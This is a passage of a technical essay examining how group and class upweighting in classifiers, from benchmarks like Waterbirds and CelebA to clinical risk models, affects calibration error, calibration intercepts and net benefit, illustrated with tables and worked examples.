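| MIMICNotes | 10% | 18.7 / 2.1 | 60.5 / 14.1 | 68.0 / 18.8 | 72.6 / 22.2 | 6.7 / 40.1 |
| CheXpert | 10% | 50.2 / 8.6 | 75.7 / 20.9 | 75.3 / 20.1 | 74.5 / 21.1 | 71.7 / 39.5 |
| CelebA | 15% | 62.6 / 3.3 | 89.7 / 7.9 | 87.4 / 7.4 | 89.0 / 8.0 | 90.4 / 8.9 |
| CivilComments | 18% | 63.7 / 8.1 | 72.5 / 12.0 | 73.3 / 12.2 | 70.6 / 12.2 | 69.6 / 16.6 |
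| Waterbirds | 23% | 69.1 / 12.9 | 86.9 / 7.0 | 77.7 / 8.0 | 78.6 / 9.1 | 91.0 / 7.1 |
| MultiNLI | 33% | 66.8 / 8.1 | 68.8 / 8.1 | 72.3 / 10.8 | 76.0 / 9.8 | 68.5 / 8.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 40% | 68.9 / 3.4 | 71.6 / 4.2 | 71.9 / 5.5 | 74.4 / 4.7 | 68.9 / 7.0 |
| MetaShift | 43% | 82.6 / 6.3 | 85.6 / 4.2 | 85.6 / 5.2 | 85.6 / 3.2 | 85.4 / 5.7 |

(These figures come from the benchmark's separate tables for each dataset. Its summary table gives much higher WGA for some datasets, such as 83.1% for ERM on MIMICNotes. That can't be the WGA of the same models, because their accuracy averaged equally over the groups is only 59.7%, and the worst group can't do better than the average.)

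The table leaves out three datasets. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no recorded attributes and their classes are the same size, so every weight is one and upweighting gives the same results as ERM. The third, NICO++, is discussed below.

### Which calibration error is it?

Confidence ECE can hide a shift in probabilities. Yang and colleagues say they report confidence ECE, but their numbers for two-label datasets look like ECE computed on the probability of one particular label.

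The DFR result on MIMICNotes is the best evidence that the reported ECE measures error in the predicted probability of one fixed label, here death, rather than in the model's confidence in whichever label it predicts. Accuracy was 43.1% with a standard deviation of 19.8 points, but ECE was 40.1 with a standard deviation of only 0.3. This makes sense if the model gave almost every patient a death risk of about 50%. Tiny differences would then decide which label it predicted, so accuracy would vary widely from run to run. Confidence ECE would vary too, because it compares that accuracy with a confidence of about 50%. The error in the death risk would stay at about 40 points because only about 10% of the patients died. The same arithmetic fits DFR on CheXpert, where the rarer label also has a share of about 10% and the ECE is 39.5.

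So these ECEs probably reflect a shift towards the rarer label. They also suggest that DFR's very high values have a separate cause. Retraining on balanced data moves the baseline probability to 50%, and a strong penalty on the final layer's parameters then keeps all the predicted probabilities close to that.

### Rare labels and large increases

Upweighting raised ECE by 37 points on CXRMultisite, by 12 on MIMICNotes and CheXpert, and by 4 or 5 on CelebA and CivilComments. On the datasets with more even labels, it changed ECE by about 2 points or less, except on Waterbirds. This roughly matches the predicted log-odds shift, because the weights multiply a label's odds more when the label is rarer. On MIMICNotes, where sex is almost unrelated to death, the weights multiply the odds of death by about 9 for both sexes. On CXRMultisite, one hospital collection has 299,089 training X-rays without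 pneumonia and 574 with it, so the weights multiply the odds of pneumonia there by 521.

MultiNLI shows that the shift must also affect enough examples to change ECE. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain a negation, and the three labels are already nearly balanced among the rest. Group weights therefore barely change most of the probabilities, and ECE stayed at 8.1.

The shift counts as an error only if the test set also resembles the training set. Yang and colleagues split MIMIC-CXR and CXRMultisite at random and processed CheXpert in the same way. CelebA's test set has nearly the same mix as its training set, as the previous section showed. For CivilComments and MIMICNotes, ERM's accuracy, precision and F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) imply that about 18% of the test comments are toxic and about 10% of the test patients died, which is similar to the training rates.

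Upweighting barely changed how well the networks told cases apart. One measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a random example with the label gets a higher score than a random example without it. AUROC went from 85.3% to 85.2% on MIMICNotes, from 98.4% to 98.0% on CelebA and from 90.0% to 89.5% on CivilComments, and it rose slightly on CheXpert. On MIMICNotes, the model ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but the risks it predicted were much less accurate. If all of those risks were too high, an ECE of 14.1 means that the model predicted an average death risk of about 24% when 10% of the patients died.

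CXRMultisite is an exception and an unusual dataset. Nine in ten patients with pneumonia come from one hospital collection, and nine in ten without it come from the other. ERM never predicted pneumonia, which made it right 98.3% of the time, with an ECE of 0.3 and a WGA of zero. Its AUROC was 93.1%, but predicting from the collection alone would give about 90%. Upweighting made the network rely less on the collection, which lowered AUROC to 75.7% because the collection is just as informative in the test set. WGA rose only to 19.4%. I would not treat the 37-point rise in ECE as typical, since few people would deploy either model.

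Resampling hardly changed that dataset's WGA and raised its ECE by only 4 points. Resampling has to reuse the same 574 X-rays repeatedly, so the network may have memorised them. If so, balancing the groups would have little effect on WGA or ECE.

### Why Waterbirds goes the other way

On Waterbirds, all four remedies raised WGA and lowered ECE. One possible reason is that the test set is closer to the balanced mix than to the training mix. *SAGE* (2026) and *Mind the GAP* (2024) both list 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background in the test set. (The count of 2,225 landbirds quoted in the previous section appears to be a misprint, because only 2,255 gives the correct total of 5,794 images. The share of waterbirds on either background is still 22%.)

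To show how much this matters, the table gives the ideal waterbird probability under different weights for the earlier photo in which fog hides the bird.

| Training | Land background | Water background | Average distance from the test set's 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.6% | 85% | 42 points |
| The two bird types count equally | 5% | 95% | 45 points |
| All four groups count equally | 50% | 50% | 28 points |

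Group weights overcorrect the probabilities for land backgrounds but still bring them closer to the right values overall. Weighting by bird type alone does not help, because it keeps the link between background and bird. The benchmark allows a rough check, since upweighting without the attributes balances only the bird types. This gave an ECE of 10.6, compared with 12.9 for ERM and 7.0 for group weights. Weighting by bird type thus did a little better than expected from the table, but ERM's ECE had a standard deviation of 1.7, and Yang and colleagues selected those models differently, by WGA on the validation set.

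Another possible reason is that the networks made fewer mistakes. If a network gives almost every image a probability close to 0 or 1, its mistakes are confident and ECE is close to the error rate.

| Waterbirds | ERM | Upweighting | Resampling | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test errors | 15.9% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| ECE | 12.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 7.1 |

ECE is between 75% and 92% of the error rate for all five methods, so the improvement in ECE seems to come mostly from fewer errors rather than lower confidence.

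I think these two explanations are the same. Birds on unusual backgrounds make up 5% of the training set but half of the test set, so a method that classifies them better makes many fewer errors on the test set. When Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups in their test accuracies as in training, upweighting instead lowered average accuracy by about 2 points. If networks are about equally overconfident in both cases, upweighting would probably raise an ECE weighted to the training mix.

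Nobody can check this from the published tables, because they give only one ECE per method, for the whole unweighted test set. The calculation would be easy for anyone who has the models. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) follows Sagawa and colleagues in weighting average accuracy to match the training mix, and ECE could use the same weights. Reporting ECE for a range of mixes would be better still. Octadion and colleagues do something similar for prediction sets, resampling the test images so that the attribute matches the label at rates from 50% to 95%.

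### NICO++ and MetaShift

NICO++ also has a test set that is balanced by design. It has 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass or dim light, and Yang and colleagues put 50 test images into each combination. Some combinations have no training images. ECE fell from 10.4 under ERM to 9.8 with upweighting, 8.8 with resampling and 8.7 with Group DRO. These falls are in the direction expected with a balanced test set, but they are small. With DFR, ECE rose to 19.4 and average accuracy was 9 points lower than with ERM.

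MetaShift doesn't fit this explanation, because its test set is not balanced. On Waterbirds, each label is split evenly between backgrounds, so the mean of a model's four group accuracies equals the mean of its two label accuracies. On MetaShift, ERM's mean group accuracy is 89.3% and its mean label accuracy is 91.2%, so the harder groups must be underrepresented in the test set.

However, the weights also have little to distort on MetaShift. Its published statistics (the largest and smallest group, the balance of labels and of backgrounds, and the correlation between them) imply that the four groups have about 35%, 34%, 22% and 9% of the training images. Weighting the groups equally then changes the odds of cat versus dog by a factor of 1.6 on one background and 4 on the other, compared with a factor of 48 for men on CelebA. If most photos clearly show a cat or a dog, such a shift would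 add almost nothing to ECE.

The fall from 6.3 to 4.2 is still unexplained, but it may have come from the choice of settings. ERM never uses the attributes, so its results should differ between the known-attribute and unknown-attribute cases only because Yang and colleagues selected the models differently. On MultiNLI, ERM's ECE was 8.1 under one selection rule and 10.7 under the other. A change of 2 or 3 points can appear without any change of method, so I doubt we can learn much about the weights from the results for MetaShift, NICO++ and MIMIC-CXR. The increases on CelebA, CheXpert and MIMICNotes are larger, and all four remedies produced them.

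(Other papers use the name MetaShift for different data. The version in *SAGE*, for example, tests cats and dogs on shelves, which its training set does not contain, so its results are not comparable with these.)

### A "negative" correlation that is usually positive

Yang and colleagues also plotted WGA against other metrics. They report that worst-case precision and ECE both have a clear negative correlation with WGA, and call this a fundamental trade-off. That description fits precision, where higher is better, but not ECE, where lower is better. A negative correlation between ECE and WGA would mean that models with higher WGA are better calibrated. The wording would make sense if the plot's ECE axis were reversed, with better calibration higher up.

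The benchmark's tables, which list 19 of the methods for each dataset, show which reading is right for the selected models. I ranked these methods by WGA and by ECE and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if they are reversed.

| Dataset | Rank correlation of WGA and ECE |
|---|---|
| CelebA | +0.44 |
| MIMICNotes | +0.24 |
| CivilComments | +0.19 |
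| CheXpert | +0.11 |
| Waterbirds | −0.63 |

On the first four datasets, higher WGA tends to go with higher ECE, which is a trade-off because higher ECE means worse calibration. On the Waterbirds test set, the correlation is negative, so there is no trade-off.

The positive correlations are weak, partly because a few methods have a high ECE for reasons unrelated to WGA. On CelebA, two methods with low WGA have an ECE of about 28, more than three times that of any other method. Without those two, the correlation is +0.87. Pooling very different methods therefore hides much of the pattern we see when we compare ERM with the four remedies directly.

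The trade-off with precision is partly a trade-off with calibration. With two labels, a model predicts the one it gives a probability of at least 50%, so if it is calibrated, at least half of its predictions of each label must be right. On MIMICNotes, 63% of the patients ERM predicted would die did die, compared with only 35% for the upweighted model. The upweighted model therefore overestimated the risk of death by at least 15 percentage points, on average, for the patients it predicted would die.

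CheXpert is more worrying because its rare label is "no disease". Upweighting made the model more likely to predict that label, and only 28% of those predictions were correct, compared with 38% under ERM. A model can have a high WGA on this dataset and still miss many diseases.

### Choosing models by their calibration error

Choosing the model with the lowest ECE gave the worst WGA, on average, of 14 criteria that Yang and colleagues tested for deciding when to stop training if nobody knows the attributes of the validation data. For each criterion, they took the point in training at which it was best on the validation set and measured how far WGA on the test set fell short of the highest available. The average shortfall was 17.9 points for the lowest ECE, compared with 2.4 for the best criterion, accuracy on the worst class.

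This looks like strong evidence that WGA and calibration conflict, but a few of the individual results suggest that there are two different problems.

| Criterion | Average loss of WGA | CelebA | MetaShift | ImageNetBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 2.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 10.2 | 18.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Lowest ECE | 17.9 | 20.5 | 20.9 | 16.9 |

On CelebA, choosing models by ECE lowered worst-group accuracy about as much as choosing them by overall accuracy. Both metrics are averages over a population with very few blond men, so a model can do well on either while performing poorly on that group.

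On MetaShift and ImageNetBG, choosing a network by overall accuracy barely reduced WGA, so there was little conflict between the average and the worst group. Choosing by ECE did badly there, probably because a network that has hardly learned anything can still have an ECE near zero. The resulting loss of WGA on ImageNetBG also had a standard deviation of 33.6 points, as one would expect if choosing by ECE sometimes led to a useless network and otherwise did little harm.

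Results with the Brier score support this interpretation. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so it penalises uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones. On MetaShift, choosing by the Brier score lowered WGA by 2.7 points instead of 20.9. The figure of 17.9 therefore shows that ECE is a bad way to choose a model, but it overstates how much WGA one must give up for good calibration.

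### How far the results carry

The benchmark measures the network's probabilities without post-hoc calibration, using models chosen for WGA alone. A team that also cared about calibration could look among the 16 settings for one with slightly lower WGA and much lower ECE, but the tables don't show whether such a setting existed.

Model selection is also harder in practice than it was here. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several remedies on small datasets whose validation sets were as unbalanced as their training sets. They found that choosing a model and its settings became unreliable with so few minority examples. The standard benchmarks make this choice easier. According to the counts in *SAGE*, the Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training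 set. In SubpopBench, DFR even retrains its final layer on validation data.

The networks are small by current standards. Yang and colleagues also tried other pretrained networks. With the attributes known, ERM's WGA on Waterbirds ranged from 39.6% to 82.7% depending on the network and its pretraining data, but they did not report ECE for these comparisons. A network that starts with better features may find fewer images ambiguous, so the same upweighting should distort its probabilities less, but this is untested.

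Newer studies add only a little. Surana trained a classifier of toxic comments on another sample of the Civil Comments data, using an even smaller language model, DistilBERT. As in SubpopBench, ECE rose with group weights and Group DRO, while AUROC changed little, from 0.940 to 0.926 and 0.928. But ERM's ECE was much lower for Surana, at 0.013 compared with 0.081 in SubpopBench. One likely reason is that Surana trained for two passes through the data, while Yang and colleagues trained for about six (assuming their default batch size), which gives a network more time to become overconfident.

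Surana reports differences in error rates between groups but not WGA. Octadion and colleagues use more recent image networks and report WGA, but measure the coverage of prediction sets instead of ECE. No study appears to report both WGA and ECE for a large language model trained with group weights or Group DRO.

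## What does upweighting do to clinical risk predictions?

Doctors act on the predicted probability itself, for example when they decide whether a woman with an ovarian tumour needs a cancer surgeon. If the model overestimates her risk, she may get treatment she doesn't need. Medical statisticians report whether predicted risks are too high or too low, which ECE does not show.

### Balancing patients with and without a disease

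Few patients in a typical medical dataset have the disease that the model should predict, and researchers often balance the data so that half the patients have it. This is the simplest case of upweighting with label-dependent weights, because the label alone defines the groups. It shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, the logarithm of the ratio of patients without the disease to patients with it. If one patient in five has cancer, balancing multiplies everyone's predicted odds by 4, which turns a risk of 10% into 31%.

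The *calibration intercept* measures such a shift. It is the constant a that best fits the test patients in

logit P(disease) = a + logit(predicted risk)

A calibrated model has an intercept of zero, and a negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high on average. If balancing only shifted the log-odds, the intercept in this example would be −log 4 = −1.39. The *calibration slope* is the multiplier on logit(predicted risk) that gives the best fit when the constant can also vary. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of overfitting. A pure log-odds shift leaves the slope at 1.

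Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured both on data from 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 20% of them. They compared three ways to balance the classes. Undersampling discards randomly chosen women without cancer, and oversampling repeats randomly chosen women with cancer. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial patients whose measurements lie somewhere on the line between those of a woman with cancer and those of one of the five women with cancer most similar to her.

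The models were logistic regressions, with and without a ridge (L2) penalty, that used the woman's age, the tumour's diameter and the number of small growths in it. Without balancing, the intercept was 0.06 for ordinary logistic regression. After balancing, intercepts ranged from −1.32 to −1.50. The formula gives −1.44, because 518 of the 2,695 women in the training set had cancer. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. Balancing raised the share of cancers found at a threshold of 50% from about 30% to about 70%. Lowering the threshold on the original model produced the same increase.

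Van den Goorbergh and colleagues then simulated 24 scenarios, with 2,500 or 5,000 training patients, between 3 and 24 predictors, and an outcome that affected 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. They repeated each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 further patients. Without balancing, median intercepts stayed between −0.05 and 0.03. With balancing, the medians were −0.7 or lower for the 30% outcome, −2.1 or lower for the 10% outcome and −4.5 or lower for the 1% outcome. The formula gives −0.85, −2.20 and −4.60 for these three outcomes.

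Balancing never improved the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it. When about 1% of 2,500 patients have the outcome, undersampling leaves about 25 patients with it and 25 without, too few to fit an ordinary logistic regression with 24 predictors.

Balancing also made many slopes fall below 1, which the formula does not predict. For undersampling, the likely cause is overfitting to the few patients left. SMOTE's artificial patients lie between real ones and so are less spread out, which probably makes the two classes look easier to separate than they are.

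### Machine-learning models and real patients

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested whether more flexible models behave the same way. They trained six algorithms, including random forests, support vector machines and XGBoost (a method that adds decision trees one at a time), on the original data and on data balanced in four ways, then compared the resulting 30 models in 18 simulated scenarios. When the outcome affected 20% of patients, almost every balanced model overestimated risk. The two algorithms that balance the classes internally overestimated risk even on the original data, with median intercepts of −1.27 and −1.30, compared with the formula's −1.39.

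Random forests trained on oversampled data were an exception and often stayed well calibrated, probably because a decision tree can keep splitting until all copies of one patient sit in a small branch of their own, where extra copies hardly affect other patients' predictions. For a similar reason, weighting examples has no effect on networks that fit all their training data. But on real data, when Carriero and colleagues predicted death within 90 days for 34,098 intensive-care patients, random forests trained on oversampled data overestimated risk too.

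The main benefit of balancing in these simulations was that it helped some algorithms rank patients. When 2% of patients had the outcome, undersampling raised the AUROC of support vector machines from 0.71 to 0.84 and that of random forests from 0.78 to 0.82. However, logistic regression reached 0.84 without balancing.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They asked the developers of several published models to retrain them on balanced data and change nothing else. Across all models, AUROC typically fell by 0.01 or less, while the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The table compares the published intercepts with the formula, using the first model listed for each dataset.

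| Predicted outcome | Share of cases | Formula | No balancing | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima women | 34.9% | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.61 | −0.63 | −0.67 |
| Raised ketones in type 1 diabetes | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.32 | −1.38 | −1.27 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
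| Death in intensive care within 48 hours | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |
| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Survival with sepsis | 92.6% | 2.53 | −0.46 | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.54 |

(The sepsis model predicts survival, the common outcome, so balancing made its predictions too low. The table omits three datasets. In two of them, the intercept was already −2.7 or lower before balancing, perhaps because the original training procedure had weighted the classes. In the third, the stated share of cases doesn't fit the reported Brier scores.)

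The formula works well for undersampling in every row. Oversampling and SMOTE sometimes caused a much smaller shift in flexible models than the formula gives. This happened in the boosted trees that predict death in intensive care, but their slope fell from 0.87 to 0.66 with oversampling and 0.71 with SMOTE. In a second model for undiagnosed diabetes, the intercept after SMOTE was −2.04, also a smaller shift than the formula gives, but the slope fell from 0.98 to 0.17. These models probably fitted the repeated or artificial patients too closely, so overconfidence replaced part of the log-odds shift, as it does in networks after long training.

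*Prediction of Cardiac Arrest in the Emergency Department Based on Machine Learning* (2020) reports that calibration improved as the classes became more balanced, contrary to the view that balancing harms it. Its results table labels only the lowest share of cases, 0.5%, as "real world". If the validation patients at the other ratios were balanced too, the formula would predict good calibration, but it would not carry over to a real emergency department. Morales, Bru-Cordero and Martínez-López (2026), in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction*, cite evidence that class weights give better calibration than artificial patients do. This is plausible for the slope, since weighting adds no artificial data, but full class weights should shift the intercept as much as artificial patients do.

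Some medical researchers report the harm in their own models. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a single-centre study from Vietnam, reports calibration intercepts between −1.00 and −1.91 and attributes them to balancing, although its test set contained only 13 deaths.

### Upweighting groups of patients

A model can also do badly for patients of a particular age, sex or race. Developers may then upweight these patients based on that attribute alone, whether or not they are ill. In theory, such weights leave the ideal risk predictions unchanged if the model can distinguish the groups. They should therefore do much less harm than class balancing, but their potential benefit is also smaller.

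Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested this on the records of 212,140 hospital patients at Stanford and about 52,000 intensive-care patients from two public databases. The models predicted death in hospital for all patients, and long stays and readmission for the Stanford patients only. They compared ERM with sampling each group equally, training a separate model for each group, choosing settings by the worst group's results, and five versions of Group DRO. They measured absolute calibration error, which resembles ECE but compares each predicted risk with a smooth curve fitted to the outcomes instead of using bins.

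ERM on all the data was best overall and for every group, with few exceptions. For predictions of death at Stanford, the exceptions include some of the groups for which ERM's calibration was worst.

| Patients | Death rate | ERM's calibration error | Method that reduced the error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.69% | 0.63 points | Separate model for each age group | 0.30 points |
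| Aged 75 to 89 | 4.08% | 0.68 points | Group DRO | 0.37 points |
| Black patients | 1.99% | 0.65 points | Equal sampling by race and ethnicity | 0.35 points |

These errors look tiny because few patients died, but the error for the youngest patients is almost as large as their death rate, so halving that error could matter. However, Pfohl and colleagues compared many methods, groups and measures, so a few improvements of this size could have arisen by chance.

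Group DRO by age also made predictions worse for other patients. Calibration error and loss rose and AUROC fell, particularly among younger patients. This probably happened because Group DRO concentrated on patients over 75, who died about six times as often as those under 30. Log loss tends to be higher where deaths are more common. The version that did the least damage subtracts from each group's loss the loss of a model that predicts the group's average risk for every patient in it. This supports Słowik and Bottou's advice to allow for how hard each group is to predict.

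Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion with images in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. They used 376,206 X-rays from Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and 222,792 from Stanford (CheXpert), and trained networks to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any finding. They compared ERM with nine other methods and measured ECE separately by race, sex and age. In their main test, detecting the absence of any finding in MIMIC-CXR, no method, including ERM, significantly beat equal sampling of the groups on any measure, including ECE. Group DRO did not significantly improve results for the worst group. In SubpopBench, by contrast, weights based on both group and label raised ECE sharply on CheXpert.

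Two methods that upweight individual patients instead of known groups gave worse and more poorly calibrated models. One of them, Just Train Twice, first trains a model by ERM and then trains a second one in which every misclassified example counts between 2 and 50 times. These weights depend heavily on the label. For example, if 30% of a set of similar X-rays are normal and the first model classifies them all as abnormal, the misclassified ones are the normal ones. If these count five times, the ideal second model predicts a 68% chance that each X-ray is normal. For a set in which 70% are normal, the same procedure gives 32%. The weights can therefore reverse the order of the predictions as well as inflate them.

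Fairness penalties, an alternative to upweighting, add a term to the loss that grows with the difference between groups, for example in their average predictions for sick patients and for healthy ones. Zhang and colleagues found that strong penalties closed the gaps in error rates but lowered AUROC and raised ECE for every group. Groups improved on one measure only by getting worse on another, for example gaining recall but losing specificity. Two of the penalties came from an earlier study of hospital records by Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), which used a slightly smaller version of the Stanford cohort. According to Zhang and colleagues, the penalties reduced performance for all groups in that study too.

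Good calibration on these X-rays would not guarantee correct risks, because the program that extracted the labels from radiologists' reports made errors. When a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the program labelled as free of findings, only 64.1% of the labels were right, and accuracy was lowest for patients over 80. A model could match these labels perfectly and still greatly overestimate the probability that elderly patients are healthy.

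### What a wrong risk costs

An intercept of −1.4 doesn't tell a hospital how many patients will get the wrong treatment. *Net benefit* does this by weighing correct treatments against unnecessary ones. Suppose doctors refer a woman to a cancer surgeon if her risk of cancer is at least 30%. This threshold implies that they accept up to 7 unnecessary referrals for every 3 necessary ones, so each unnecessary referral cancels 3/7 of the value of a necessary one. For N patients and a threshold t,

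net benefit = (true positives / N) − [t / (1 − t)] · (false positives / N)

Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, 600 have a 10% risk of cancer and 400 have a 35% risk. That gives 200 women with cancer and 800 without, so balancing the classes multiplies the predicted odds by 4.

| Model | Predicted risks | Women referred | Cancers among them | Net benefit |
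|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% and 35% | 400 | 140 | 0.029 |
| Trained on balanced classes | 31% and 68% | 1,000 | 200 | −0.143 |

The second model finds 60 more cancers but causes 540 more unnecessary referrals. By the doctors' valuation, referring nobody would be better than using this model. In Van den Goorbergh and colleagues' real ovarian data, the balanced models also had negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above. The shift harms women with true risks between about 10% and 30% by moving them over the threshold.

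In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) study how doctors should set the treatment threshold when they know only that predicted risks are off by at most α. They choose the threshold that minimizes the worst-case loss of net benefit. The usual threshold t remains the best choice if it lies between α and 1 − α. If t is below α, they recommend lowering it to 2t − α, or to zero if that is negative. For example, with t = 5% and errors of up to 8 points, doctors should treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 2%, because missing an ill patient is 19 times as harmful as treating a healthy one.

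This rule assumes the risks could be wrong in either direction. After class balancing, we know they are too high, so lowering the threshold would add to the overtreatment.

Rothblum and Yona also connect calibration with *clinical harm*, which occurs when using a model gives a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one. A model can be harmful for a subgroup but not for the population as a whole. In the earlier clinic example, 10% of 900 majority patients and 30% of 100 minority patients are ill, and the model cannot distinguish the two groups. Suppose doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 15%.

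| Model | Predicted risk | Patients treated | Net benefit, majority | Net benefit, minority | Net benefit, whole clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12% | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The two groups count equally | 20% | Everyone | −0.059 | 0.176 | −0.035 |

ERM has an ECE of zero in this clinic, but it harms the minority, who would do much better if everyone in their group were treated than if the clinic followed the model. Upweighting the minority removes that harm but causes overtreatment in the majority. The harm from overtreatment outweighs the gain because the majority is nine times as large. A model that could tell the groups apart would recommend treatment only for the minority, and the clinic's net benefit would rise to 0.018.

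## Does upweighting make confidence more reliable for the minority group itself?

In the earlier clinic example, where the model could not tell the two groups apart, upweighting the minority raised overall ECE from zero to 0.08 but brought the minority's predicted risk closer to the truth. Overall ECE can therefore rise even as predictions for the minority become more reliable. It is hard to tell whether this happens in real models, partly because "the minority" can mean an attribute group, such as Black patients, or a group defined partly by its label, such as waterbirds on land, and the answer differs between the two. ECE also measures calibration poorly in small groups of either kind.

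### Groups that contain only one label

Every bird in the group "waterbirds on land" is a waterbird, so a model is calibrated within that group only if it gives each one a waterbird probability of 1. A "worst-group ECE" calculated from the model's confidence in whichever label it picks is misleading. Suppose there are 200 birds on land, and a second model is trained with 3.5 times the weight on waterbirds.

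| Photos | Waterbirds among them | Waterbird probability, ERM | Waterbird probability, upweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 blurry | 30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 100 clearer | 90 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The ERM model is perfectly calibrated on the 200 birds. But among the 120 waterbirds, it gets the 30 blurry ones wrong with 70% confidence and the 90 clearer ones right with 90% confidence, so its ECE within the group is 30/120 × 0.7 + 90/120 × 0.1 = 0.25. The upweighted model gets all 120 right, with an ECE of 0.12 within the group. Upweighting therefore about halves "worst-group ECE" even though it makes the probabilities much worse overall, raising ECE on all 200 birds from 0 to 0.18.

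If a network gives nearly every image the same high confidence, worst-group ECE depends almost entirely on WGA. For example, if confidence were 95% throughout, the Waterbirds WGAs of 63.7% for ERM and 88.0% for upweighting would correspond to calibration errors of 0.31 and 0.07.

### Calibration among men and among women

Calibration within an attribute group is a real requirement. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, define it as

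P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and every group g

where Y is the outcome, R the predicted risk and G the group. If this fails, two people with the same predicted risk can face different true risks because they belong to different groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes the usual objection to this, which is that decisions based on the score are then less justified for one group than for the other.

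Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show when a model can meet the requirement. The best possible predictor that knows the attribute is calibrated within every attribute group. Without the attribute, the best predictor is sure to have this property only if the attribute adds no information about the label once the input is known. Comparing people who share a *label* is a different demand. Even the best predictor usually gives sick men and sick women different distributions of scores. (A later section discusses the theorems about such conflicts.)

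They also consider training data that over-represent particular combinations of attribute and label, as the usual group weights are designed to do. The same score can then mean different things in different groups.

On CelebA, for example, when all four groups have equal weight, a score of 84% for blond hair corresponds to a true probability of 10% for a man but 63% for a woman. So in theory, the usual group weights make the probabilities much less reliable for men as a whole, even though they help the model recognise blond men.

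Weights based on the attribute alone don't have this problem, and the hospital studies in the previous section found a few small gains from them. But differences that small are hard to measure.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a model gives 1,000 online comments a 70% probability of being toxic. Of these, 800 mention no identity group, and 580 of them (72.5%) are toxic. The other 200 mention one, and 120 of them (60%) are toxic. Since 700 of the 1,000 comments are toxic, the pooled ECE is zero, even though the model's probability is 10 points too high for the comments that mention an identity group. A second model gives those 200 comments a probability of 62% and is otherwise identical.

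| Model | ECE, no identity mentioned | ECE, identity mentioned | Pooled ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Second | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.024 |

The second model is much better calibrated for the minority and no worse for the majority, but its pooled ECE is higher. The first model gave both groups the same score, so their errors cancelled when pooled. The second model puts the two groups in different bins, so the majority's error now adds to the pooled ECE.

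Errors can also cancel inside a group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that scores can be calibrated for one grouping and miscalibrated for another, so calibration for men and for women doesn't guarantee calibration for old and young patients. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give the example of a cancer model that is calibrated at a predicted risk of 60%. The people with this score might fall into two equally large groups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do.

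They use an existing decomposition of the expected value of a proper loss:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The *grouping loss* measures how much true risk varies among people with the same score. In the cancer example, the two kinds of people must be equally common, so under squared error the calibration loss is zero, the grouping loss is 0.16, and the irreducible loss is 0.08. The grouping loss can't be calculated exactly because true risks are unknown. However, splitting people with the same score into regions of similar inputs and comparing outcomes between regions gives a lower bound. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used this method to find grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, particularly when the test data differed from the training data.

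### Small groups look badly calibrated

Even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE on a finite sample. If the true probability is 0.8 and a bin holds 10 cases, the observed share will usually be somewhat above or below 0.8. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these random errors add up instead of cancelling. For m cases per bin and a true probability p, the expected gap is about

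√(2p(1 − p) / (πm))

With p = 0.8 and 15 equally full bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.10 on 150 cases and 0.01 on 15,000. Comparing groups of these sizes would suggest a tenfold difference in calibration even though the model is perfectly calibrated on both.

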